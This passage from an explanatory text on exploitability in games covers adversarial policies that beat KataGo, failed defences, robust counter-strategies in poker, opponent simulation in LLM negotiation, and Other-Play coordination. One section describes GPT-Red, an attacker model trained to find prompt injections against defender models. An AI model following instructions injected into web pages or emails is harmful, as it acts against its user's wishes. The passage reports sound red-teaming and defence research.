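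Dewey and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. An attacker with layers four times as wide did no better, which makes it less likely that the network was too small. But both attackers used the same learning algorithm, and a different one might find weaknesses that both missed. The decline from 1 to 0.25 shows that Solly became harder for this kind of attacker to beat, but its true exploitability could have fallen by less.

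A failed attack is stronger evidence that a policy is hard to exploit if the same attacker has come close to the exact answer on policies with known exploitability, as in the tests with always-call and random players. But those tests also show that an attacker can do very well on one policy and miss a third of the exploitability of another.

### When thinking takes time

So far, the researcher has supplied the computation needed to find a best response. An agent that has to work out its response during play uses time it could have spent on later moves or other games.

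In Lisý and Bowling's tests against Slumbot, the second-placed program of 2016, the version of local best response that could only fold or call won 0.522 big blinds per hand. The version with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds won 3.763. Playing 1,000 hands took at most half an hour with the simple version and up to eight hours with the 56-bet version. At those speeds, the simple version would win about 1,040 big blinds per hour of computing and the 56-bet version about 470. An agent should therefore use the 56-bet version if the number of hands is fixed, and the simple version if computing time is fixed and it can play any number of hands.

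The same reasoning applies to choosing an algorithm. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares search methods under equal computing budgets, since a method that wins only because it runs for longer may be useless under a strict time limit. Dewey and colleagues found that language models played Liar's Poker better, and used less text to reason, when given Solly's existing policy as a guide than when they worked out moves from scratch.

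The best response can also depend on how much memory a strategy uses. Tit-for-tat and constant cooperation earn the same against a tit-for-tat opponent, but tit-for-tat needs two internal states and constant cooperation needs only one. If each state carries even a small penalty, a player should therefore always cooperate. However, a player who always cooperates cannot respond if the opponent changes and starts to defect.

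## What do agents trained only to win against one opponent show?

An agent can be close to a best response to one opponent and still be a very poor player. For example, a Go program trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, won almost every game against it but lost to human amateurs.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learned by self-play with a network and a tree search, much as AlphaZero did. Its strength depends on the number of "visits", roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

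They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Their method changes self-play in a few ways:

- The adversary plays against KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When the adversary's search looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent plays like the searcher.
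- The adversary's network starts out random and would lose every game to KataGo at full strength. It therefore begins against an early version without search. Each time its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches more.

In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass. The first adversary used 0.13 percent as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, territory that still contained those stones scored nothing.

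Wang and colleagues added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version. This one leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures all of it. Its training took about 14 percent of KataGo's compute, and it also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

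| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary plays each colour equally often, the adversary's 97.3 percent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

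### Beating KataGo without playing well

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which forms a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Self-play should in principle solve games like Go, where both players see everything, but KataGo's training reached only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. Searching beyond 600 visits per move did not help the adversary, which suggests it was not winning by looking further ahead.

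A person can learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The KataGo result shows that a superhuman record is very little evidence of how exploitable an agent is. Years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not exposed the weakness either. The adversary beats KataGo but is not a strong player in general, because it learned to play only in the positions that KataGo's habits lead to. Even a different version of KataGo could defeat it, since an adversary that beat an early version did poorly against later ones.

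Agents show a milder form of this narrowness in *Big 2*, a card game in which players race to empty their hands. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents trained by self-play did better than agents trained only against one fixed, rule-based player. The paper's suggested explanation is that a deterministic opponent keeps leading games into the same situations.

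### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack (the ring trick) was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether this defence and two others would hold against adversaries that kept training.

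Fine-tuning overcame the first defence, raising the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 percent with 8 percent of the compute used for the defence. The new attack was only a slight variant of the old one. KataGo's developer then added positions from the newer attacks to the training games, but Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat the updated program. They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

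The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo's network trained on a mixture of 82 percent self-play games and 18 percent games against the latest adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved network. The final network beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, which had never played against the intermediate networks, won 81 percent of games against it after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's compute. The final network was playing at 512 visits, above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues give as the threshold for superhuman play.

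The third defence replaced the convolutional network used in most Go programs with a transformer. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge locally whether a group of stones is safe, and that this fails for a large ring. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it played at about the level of the best humans, but a fine-tuned adversary still won 78 percent of games against it.

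The table lists results against the defended programs. The figures for December 2023 come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
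| After nine rounds, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97 percent of games, while the new adversary almost always lost to the nine-round network. Attackers with more compute could still win, as the last adversary in the series did in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

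### Has anyone fixed it since?

Nobody appears to have published a defence that withstood a newly trained adversary. The most encouraging result is from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), who alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, their measure of how likely the attack was to succeed was 70 percent for a purely convolutional network and 24 percent for the mixed one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the nine-round experiment shows that a network can resist an old attack and still be vulnerable to a new one.

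KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, these networks are stronger and more efficient, but there is no mention of cyclic attacks. The switch alone may not help much against those attacks, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to them.

In the same month, former world champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing like fools, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This account is secondhand, and it is not a test of the newest networks.

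A match a month earlier shows how far this is from ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin apparently won by conventional play, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Pelrine had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap.

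### Are the rings simply missing from training?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions, as Tesauro warned about games without dice, and large rings of stones are rare in ordinary games. The network could learn to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works for common shapes but fails for rings.

Ju and colleagues trained both of their full-board Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Human players rarely build such rings either, so the weakness may come from training on too few of these positions, whether the games are from humans or self-play. That can't be the whole explanation, because the defended networks had seen many rings and still lost to new variants that people find just as easy to handle. These networks seem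 to learn each kind of ring almost separately.

Changing where self-play games begin is one way to test the explanation. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes Go-Exploit, which starts some games from the usual position and the rest from an archive of positions reached in earlier games. Researchers could train two networks with the same compute, one with the archive and one without, and then train a new adversary against each. If unvisited positions are the problem, the network trained with the archive should be harder to beat.

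A negative result would not settle the question, because the archive holds only positions that self-play has already produced. KataGo also varied its starting positions before anyone found the attack. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), it does this by playing some random opening moves or slightly altering positions from past games.

A better test would add opponents trained to find weaknesses, as AlphaStar's exploiters were. Tseng and colleagues propose PSRO or the regularised self-play behind DeepNash. In Go, where good play doesn't require randomising, regularisation could help only by keeping the games more varied. PSRO would need a lot of compute, since training the adversaries in the nine-round defence already took 18 times as much as training the defender.

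### An adversary that removes options

The Go adversaries only place stones or pass, like any other player. The adversary in *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) can remove some of the victim's legal actions, such as raising in poker, before the victim acts. The victim learns by self-play under these restrictions, while the adversary learns which removals hurt the victim most.

In Leduc poker, a victim trained with DQN lost 0.10 per hand without interference, 1.17 when actions were removed at random and 2.57 when the adversary chose which actions to remove. In a version with 40 cards instead of 6, the losses were 0.09, 0.63 and 3.00. The damage depends on where the adversary removes actions. When Kujur restricted the same number of situations in both conditions, the victim lost 2.32 with learned removals and 1.03 with random ones. In a chase on a small grid, always removing the move "up"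 did no harm because the victim took another route, but learned removals lowered its average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

Kujur's victims did not recover with further training, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they learned badly. In the one-bet poker game from earlier, player B wins an average of 0.5 chips per hand at the equilibrium. If B can no longer fold, A's best plan is to bet only with the best card. B then loses 2 chips half the time and wins the 2-chip pot the other half, averaging 0. If B can no longer call, A bets every hand and B again averages 0. Under either restriction, even a perfect player's average winnings fall from 0.5 chips to 0.

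So these losses do not measure the exploitability of the victim's original policy, which is defined for the original game. Finding out how much of the damage comes from poor learning would require comparing the victim's result with its result at equilibrium in the restricted game.

### Attackers and defenders among language models

Language models that read web pages or emails face a similar problem with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material to make the model do something its user did not ask for. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one language model to find such attacks while training others to resist them. The attacker earns reward when it causes a genuine failure within set limits, and the defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

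In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, kept its attacks more varied. In one demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked against one often failed against the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

Suppose one kind of attack works only on defender 1 and another only on defender 2. An attacker that faces only defender 1 can always use the first kind and gains nothing by learning anything else. If it then meets each defender half the time, it succeeds only half the time, while an attacker that can tell the defenders apart and use the right attack on each succeeds every time.

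A defender that keeps learning may also be enough to prevent this narrowing. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model played both attacker and defender, and its attacks stayed diverse, while those of an attacker trained alone converged on a few patterns. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had practised against. But attacks also narrowed in their self-play with a single defender. They call those experiments preliminary and give no figures. The two projects differ in scale and in the kinds of attack they study, so the evidence does not show when one changing defender is enough.

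For language models, as in the drone races, a population helps because its members vary. A defender trained against an attacker with only a few tricks learns to block only those. Similarly, KataGo trained on recorded cyclic attacks and then lost to variants of them.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. In a later exercise, GPT-Red could try out attacks on each model before submitting one. It succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4 percent of the time, a lower rate than against any earlier model tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by human testers. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Continuing its training against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, since the original Go adversary also won no games against the retrained KataGo until the adversary resumed training.

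## Should an agent best-respond to its model of an opponent?

Unlike the Go adversaries, most agents cannot run their opponent's network on any position. They rely on an opponent model, which estimates how another player will act from that player's observed behavior. A best response to the model earns the most if the model is right, but it can lose heavily if the model is slightly wrong. In poker, hedging against errors in the model can keep much of the profit with a small part of the risk.

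### Small errors and unseen situations

Suppose an agent plays 30 games against the 40/30/30 opponent from the first section and sees 9 rocks, 11 papers and 10 scissors, which could easily happen by chance. The best response to those frequencies is to play scissors every time. Against the real opponent, scissors loses an average of 0.1 per game, and an opponent that noticed the pattern could win every game with rock. A best response ignores how reliable the estimate is, so a few chance results can switch the agent from always playing one action to always playing another.

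A second problem in larger games is that the agent never sees its opponent in most of the possible situations, but its model must still predict what the opponent would do there. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) filled such gaps in poker by assuming that the opponent would call. The best response then steers the game towards unseen situations where calling would be a mistake, because they look profitable under that assumption.

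Researchers tested best responses in two-player limit hold'em. They watched each of seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands, against a simple player that called and raised equally often. They counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game.

Each response beat the program it was built for, but most did badly against the other programs. A60 was so weak that the response built for it won 2,170 thousandths of a big blind per hand, yet all six of the other responses lost to A60. Against A80, another weak program, the response built for A60 lost 701 thousandths per hand, close to what a player would lose by folding every hand.

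A response won less even against a near-copy of the program it was built to beat. S1239 and S1399 came from the same solving method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the response built for S1399 won 75 per hand, while the response built for S1239 won 106.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues hedge by solving a modified game. Before each hand, a coin toss hidden from the agent decides whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability p, or can play any way it likes. The agent's policy in a Nash equilibrium of this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium policy of the original game when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

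For the 40/30/30 model, there are only three answers:

| p | Restricted Nash response | Earns against the model | Loses at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/6 | one third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/6 and 20/21 | one third rock, two thirds paper | 0.067 | 1/3 |
| Above 20/21 | always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

When p is below 5/6, the opponent can hide its bias. At p = 0.8, for example, the model contributes 32 percent rock and 24 percent each of paper and scissors. The opponent can use the remaining 20 percent, mostly on paper and scissors, to bring all three moves to one third, leaving the agent nothing to exploit. Above 5/6, the model alone contributes more than one third rock, so the opponent can't hide its bias and the agent mostly plays paper. The opponent plays more scissors in its free games, so the agent also plays some rock. Above 20/21, the opponent has so few free games that it is no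 longer worth playing rock to guard against them.

The middle policy, a restricted response, is also better than switching at random between the equilibrium and the best response. To earn 0.067 by switching, the agent would have to play the best response two thirds of the time, and it would lose an average of 2/3 per game to an opponent who always played scissors. The restricted response loses at most half as much.

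Johanson and colleagues proved that, in general, no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the agent's equilibrium policy in the modified game. When the opponent is free to depart from the model, it minimizes the agent's payoff. The agent's payoff in the modified game is therefore p times its earnings against the model plus 1 − p times its worst-case result. If a policy earned more against the model without being more exploitable, it would also earn more in the modified game, and the agent would switch to it.

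How much an agent gives up by hedging against a wrong belief depends on the game. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyzes matching pennies when a player has a belief about which side the opponent will choose. With stakes of 1, acting on the belief gives the best possible payoff if the belief is right and falls 2 short of it if the belief is wrong. Tossing a coin falls 1 short on average either way. For every policy in between, the two shortfalls add up to 2, so reducing the shortfall when the belief is wrong increases the shortfall when it is right by the same amount.

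### Win rates in poker

The trade-off is much more favourable in poker. Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each of the seven target programs, so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game. They compared the responses with CFR5, a near-equilibrium program. Each cell in the table shows winnings against the target, then average winnings against the other seven programs, including CFR5. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

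| Target | Full best response | Restricted response | CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 / −63 | 234 / 32 | 123 / 46 |
| A60 | 2170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| S1239 | 106 / −11 | 111 / 52 | 70 / 54 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |
| S2298 | 33 / −2 | 31 / 57 | 17 / 62 |

The restricted responses always won more than CFR5 against their targets and always won less against the other programs. The better choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to meet the target. If the opponent is either PsOpti4 or one of the other seven programs, chosen at random, the restricted response to PsOpti4 beats CFR5 when the chance of meeting PsOpti4 is above about 31 percent. The full best response beats CFR5 only when that chance is above about 69 percent.

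Against S1239, the restricted response even won slightly more than the full best response. The full best response is optimal only against the model built from the recorded counts in the simplified game, and the real program in the real game differs slightly from that model.

Johanson and colleagues also built a player that stored four responses and chose between them during a match, mostly using whichever had won the most so far. They tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that had not been used to build the responses. The player won more than CFR5 did when it stored restricted responses, but did poorly when it stored full best responses.

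### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

A single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable, but an agent usually has thousands of observations of common situations and none of rare ones. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports three problems this caused. The target opponent was a slightly too aggressive program modelled on one called Orange, and no policy in the simplified game could win more than 0.028 bets per game from it.

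- With a million observed games, raising p kept increasing the winnings against the model, but beyond some point the winnings against the real program fell. The response had overfitted to the model.
- With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response easier to exploit and also less profitable.
- A million games of the program playing against itself were useless, because it never reached many of the situations that the response would lead it into.

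Their solution, the data-biased response, sets the probability separately for each information state I. The opponent's chance of choosing action a there is

σ(I, a) = P(I) · model(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) · free(I, a)

where "free" is whatever the opponent would choose if it were not following the model. In one version, P(I) rises in a straight line from 0 with no observations to a chosen maximum with ten. After three observations, the opponent follows the model with 30 percent of that maximum probability. Where the agent has no observations, P(I) is 0, so the agent prepares for the worst and does not need a default guess such as "the opponent calls".

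This removed the overfitting even when the maximum was 1, except in a version that trusted the model fully after a single observation. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the responses gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, as long as the maximum was below 1. Games the target played against itself also became useful, though less so than its games against the simple player.

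### Risking only the opponent's gifts

Restricted and data-biased responses can still lose on average to an opponent who anticipates them. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked whether an agent can exploit an opponent over a repeated game without that risk. Their answer depends on gifts, which are opponent moves that lose on average even against an equilibrium policy. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), their algorithms keep a running total of what the opponent has given away.

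In one version, the agent starts with an account k of 0 and may only play policies whose exploitability is at most k. After each round the account changes:

k ← k + U(π, b) − v

U(π, b) is the average payoff of the agent's policy π against the opponent's move b, and v is the value of the game. Because U averages over the agent's own random choices, the agent gets no credit for lucky outcomes of those choices. The account can never fall below 0, so the agent's expected total over any T rounds is at least Tv, however the opponent plays.

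There are no gifts in rock-paper-scissors, because every move breaks even on average against the equal mixture. Even with a perfect model of the 40/30/30 opponent, the agent has to keep playing the equal mixture and earn nothing on average. Suppose the opponent has a fourth move, "pass", which loses 1 to everything. After the first pass, the account is 1, and the agent may play paper in the next game. If the opponent plays rock, the account rises to 2, but if the opponent plays scissors, the account falls to 0 and the agent goes back to the equal mixture.

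Other definitions of safety are less strict. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) covers games where folded hands stay hidden. It requires the worst-case result of every policy the agent plays to stay within a fixed margin of a reference policy's, even if the agent is playing that policy only to learn about the opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) requires only that adapting does not make the agent more exploitable than it already was. This suits large games, where the agent's normal policy is exploitable anyway.

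### What equilibrium play gives up

A player who never takes a risk can miss most of the available profit. For example, CFR5 won 93 per hand from A60, while the best response won more than twenty times as much. For this reason, *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls equilibrium play overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality.

Winning more from weak players can also decide competitions. Johanson and Bowling report that in two successive years, the programs that won the poker competition's event for total winnings lost to some opponents but won the most from the weakest. Ganzfried's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* reports that an adaptive algorithm had significantly higher win rates than a near-equilibrium policy against several limit hold'em programs, including competition entrants.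 But Ganzfried (2025) judges in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a neural network to adapt during a match of Leduc poker. Its input includes all earlier hands against the same opponent. It learned with PPO against strong past versions of itself, a wider set of older versions, and hand-written weak players such as one that almost always raises. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand against two groups of weak players.

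| Opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem, record hidden | AlphaExploitem | Exact best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 12 new ones | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The equilibrium policy earned a little over a quarter of the available winnings, while AlphaExploitem earned 72 percent against familiar opponents and 60 percent against new ones. AlphaExploitem won about half as much when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, so much of its gain came from adapting to the particular opponent. However, these opponents were very weak and never changed their policies.

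The gains are smaller against opponents closer to equilibrium. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a similar network, StratFormer, for Leduc poker to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium policy and the best response to each training opponent, with more weight on the best response for weaker opponents. Against 12 new opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium policy did on the same cards. Most of that gain came from one opponent that raised far too often, against which StratFormer gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain was about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium policy against four of the 12, including by 0.171 against a player that called slightly too often. The researchers suggest that it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds.

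Both teams also tested their agents against an equilibrium policy. AlphaExploitem nearly broke even, and StratFormer did 0.05 worse than the equilibrium policy did against itself. These results do not show that the agents are safe, because an equilibrium policy does not try to exploit anyone. For example, "always paper" breaks even against the equal mixture but is as exploitable as a policy can be. Neither team reports how much a best response would win against its agent.

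### Measuring the risk before playing

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, calculate that risk before the agent plays a policy. Their method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), works in repeated hands of Leduc poker as follows:

1. The agent groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only once a confidence interval around the observed frequency lies clearly beyond the equilibrium frequency.
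2. It builds a cautious model that includes only the confirmed differences, each at the smallest size the interval allows.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model with various values of p.
4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each one and plays it only if the result is within a fixed budget.

If the model is wrong, the agent may win less, but its expected loss per hand cannot exceed the budget, apart from a tiny numerical error. Li and Huang tested the method with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand against 24 opponents, in 10 runs of 800 hands each. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly almost everywhere. Li and Huang measured gains relative to the value of the game, over the last fifth of the hands.

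| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any policy it played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response once test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | – |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Playing the best response half the time earned slightly more than CS-RNR but was almost 14 times as exploitable. The restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 came close to CS-RNR and stayed within the budget, though it had no guarantee of doing so. In a smaller test, fixing p at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 percent.

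The budget matters most against opponents that set traps. Against one test opponent that played badly at first and then switched to a best response, CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

CS-RNR still captured only 18 percent of the available profit, because small deviations take a long time to confirm. It takes about a thousand observations to detect that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. Among the 12 opponents with small deviations everywhere, the agent had begun exploiting one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, a best response would gain about 1.3 chips per hand from a mistake that three opponents made, but the situation came up so rarely that CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

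The exact check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it requires a pass over the whole game tree, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it cannot guarantee that a policy stays within a budget.

### Simulating the other negotiator

When an agent negotiates in ordinary language, it cannot count how often the opponent makes each move, because the same message rarely appears twice. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the opponent model. This second model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent's part.

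At each turn, the acting model generates five strategies and writes a message for each. The two models then simulate the rest of the negotiation after each message, and the agent sends the message that led to the best result. This approximates a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour, as in fictitious play.

Liu and colleagues prove that no single policy is best against every opponent in their games. For any fixed policy, there is an opponent that accepts a deal only if it comes with the message that the policy is least likely to send. They also prove that the loss from responding to an imperfect model is at most proportional to the model's total error over the opponent's turns, where the error at each turn is the largest in any situation that could arise there. A model can match everything the opponent has done so far and still have a large error in a situation nobody has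 seen.

In unfamiliar situations, the opponent model is instructed to predict the outcome that favours the agent, whereas a data-biased response assumes the worst. Optimism makes more sense in these negotiations because an agent whose offer is rejected gets 0 and learns something for the next round. In poker, an optimistic guess could lose the agent many chips.

In the main experiment, a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with a cost of 43 bargained repeatedly over a price. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also see all the earlier rounds. The table shows how much three methods improved the acting model's normalised reward, averaged over ten runs.

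| Acting model and role | Longer reasoning | Model picks a message without simulating | Opponent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | – | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | – | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation had the highest average in every row, but the margins of error are mostly between 1.5 and 3 points. Its advantage over picking a message without simulating is therefore clear for the Qwen and Llama buyers and negligible for the Qwen seller. In a separate test with Gemini, simulating four messages per turn used about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the plain model. Simulating ten used about 29 times as many and gave almost the same reward as simulating four.

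The researchers also tested a trading game in which each agent holds resources the other values more, so both can gain from trading. The combined value of the two agents' resources was highest when each simulated the other.

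## Why can a perfect partner for oneself be a poor partner for others?

When two players share the same reward, as in the matching game with A and B, neither gains by exploiting the other, and self-play usually finds policies that work very well together. But each training run may find a different pair of policies, and policies from different runs often fail together. The laser tag agents described earlier lost up to 72 percent of their score when they changed partners.

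### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without talking to the other. They earn the lever's value if they pick the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers and picks it every time, but which one depends on chance events in training. It scores 1.0 with its own copy. Two agents from separate runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both picked the 0.9 lever, but an algorithm that maximises the self-play score never chooses that lever, because any of the others gives a higher score with a copy.

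Each self-play agent is a best response to its training partner, since "always lever 3" is the only best response to "always lever 3". The 0.9 lever is not a best response to a partner who has settled on an unknown 1.0 lever, because it earns nothing, while guessing among the nine 1.0 levers earns 0.11 on average. Choosing the 0.9 lever is safe only if the partner's designer has reasoned the same way.

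Hu and colleagues call this problem zero-shot coordination. Several designers build agents that must work together the first time they meet. The designers can agree on a learning method but not on how to play.

### Other-Play

Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game:

π* = argmax over π of E over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, J is their expected return, and φ is a symmetry, meaning a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of reshuffling the nine 1.0 levers. If a policy always picks lever 3, its partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so its expected return is 0.11. No reshuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so choosing it still returns 0.9, and it would be the right choice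 even if its reward were only 0.2.

Hu and colleagues proved that if all designers use Other-Play, none of them gains by switching to another method, and no other arrangement with this property gives them a higher reward. The proof assumes that the levers carry no labels the designers could use. But people often share such cues, so two strangers might both try the leftmost lever.

Each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game, and the rest of self-play stays the same. The designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance.

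### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrong plays end the game.

In Hanabi, self-play agents can develop private codes for hints. In one pair of agents trained separately, one used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other read it as "play your second card". Swapping the colours does not change the game, so Hu and colleagues used colour permutations as the symmetries for Other-Play. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random seed and the network design, and paired them in cross-play. The auxiliary task in the table trains the network to predict whether a card is playable.

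| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowers self-play scores and greatly improves cross-play scores, but it cannot remove codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

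Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with the strongest earlier self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. This gap was hard to predict from cross-play, where the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

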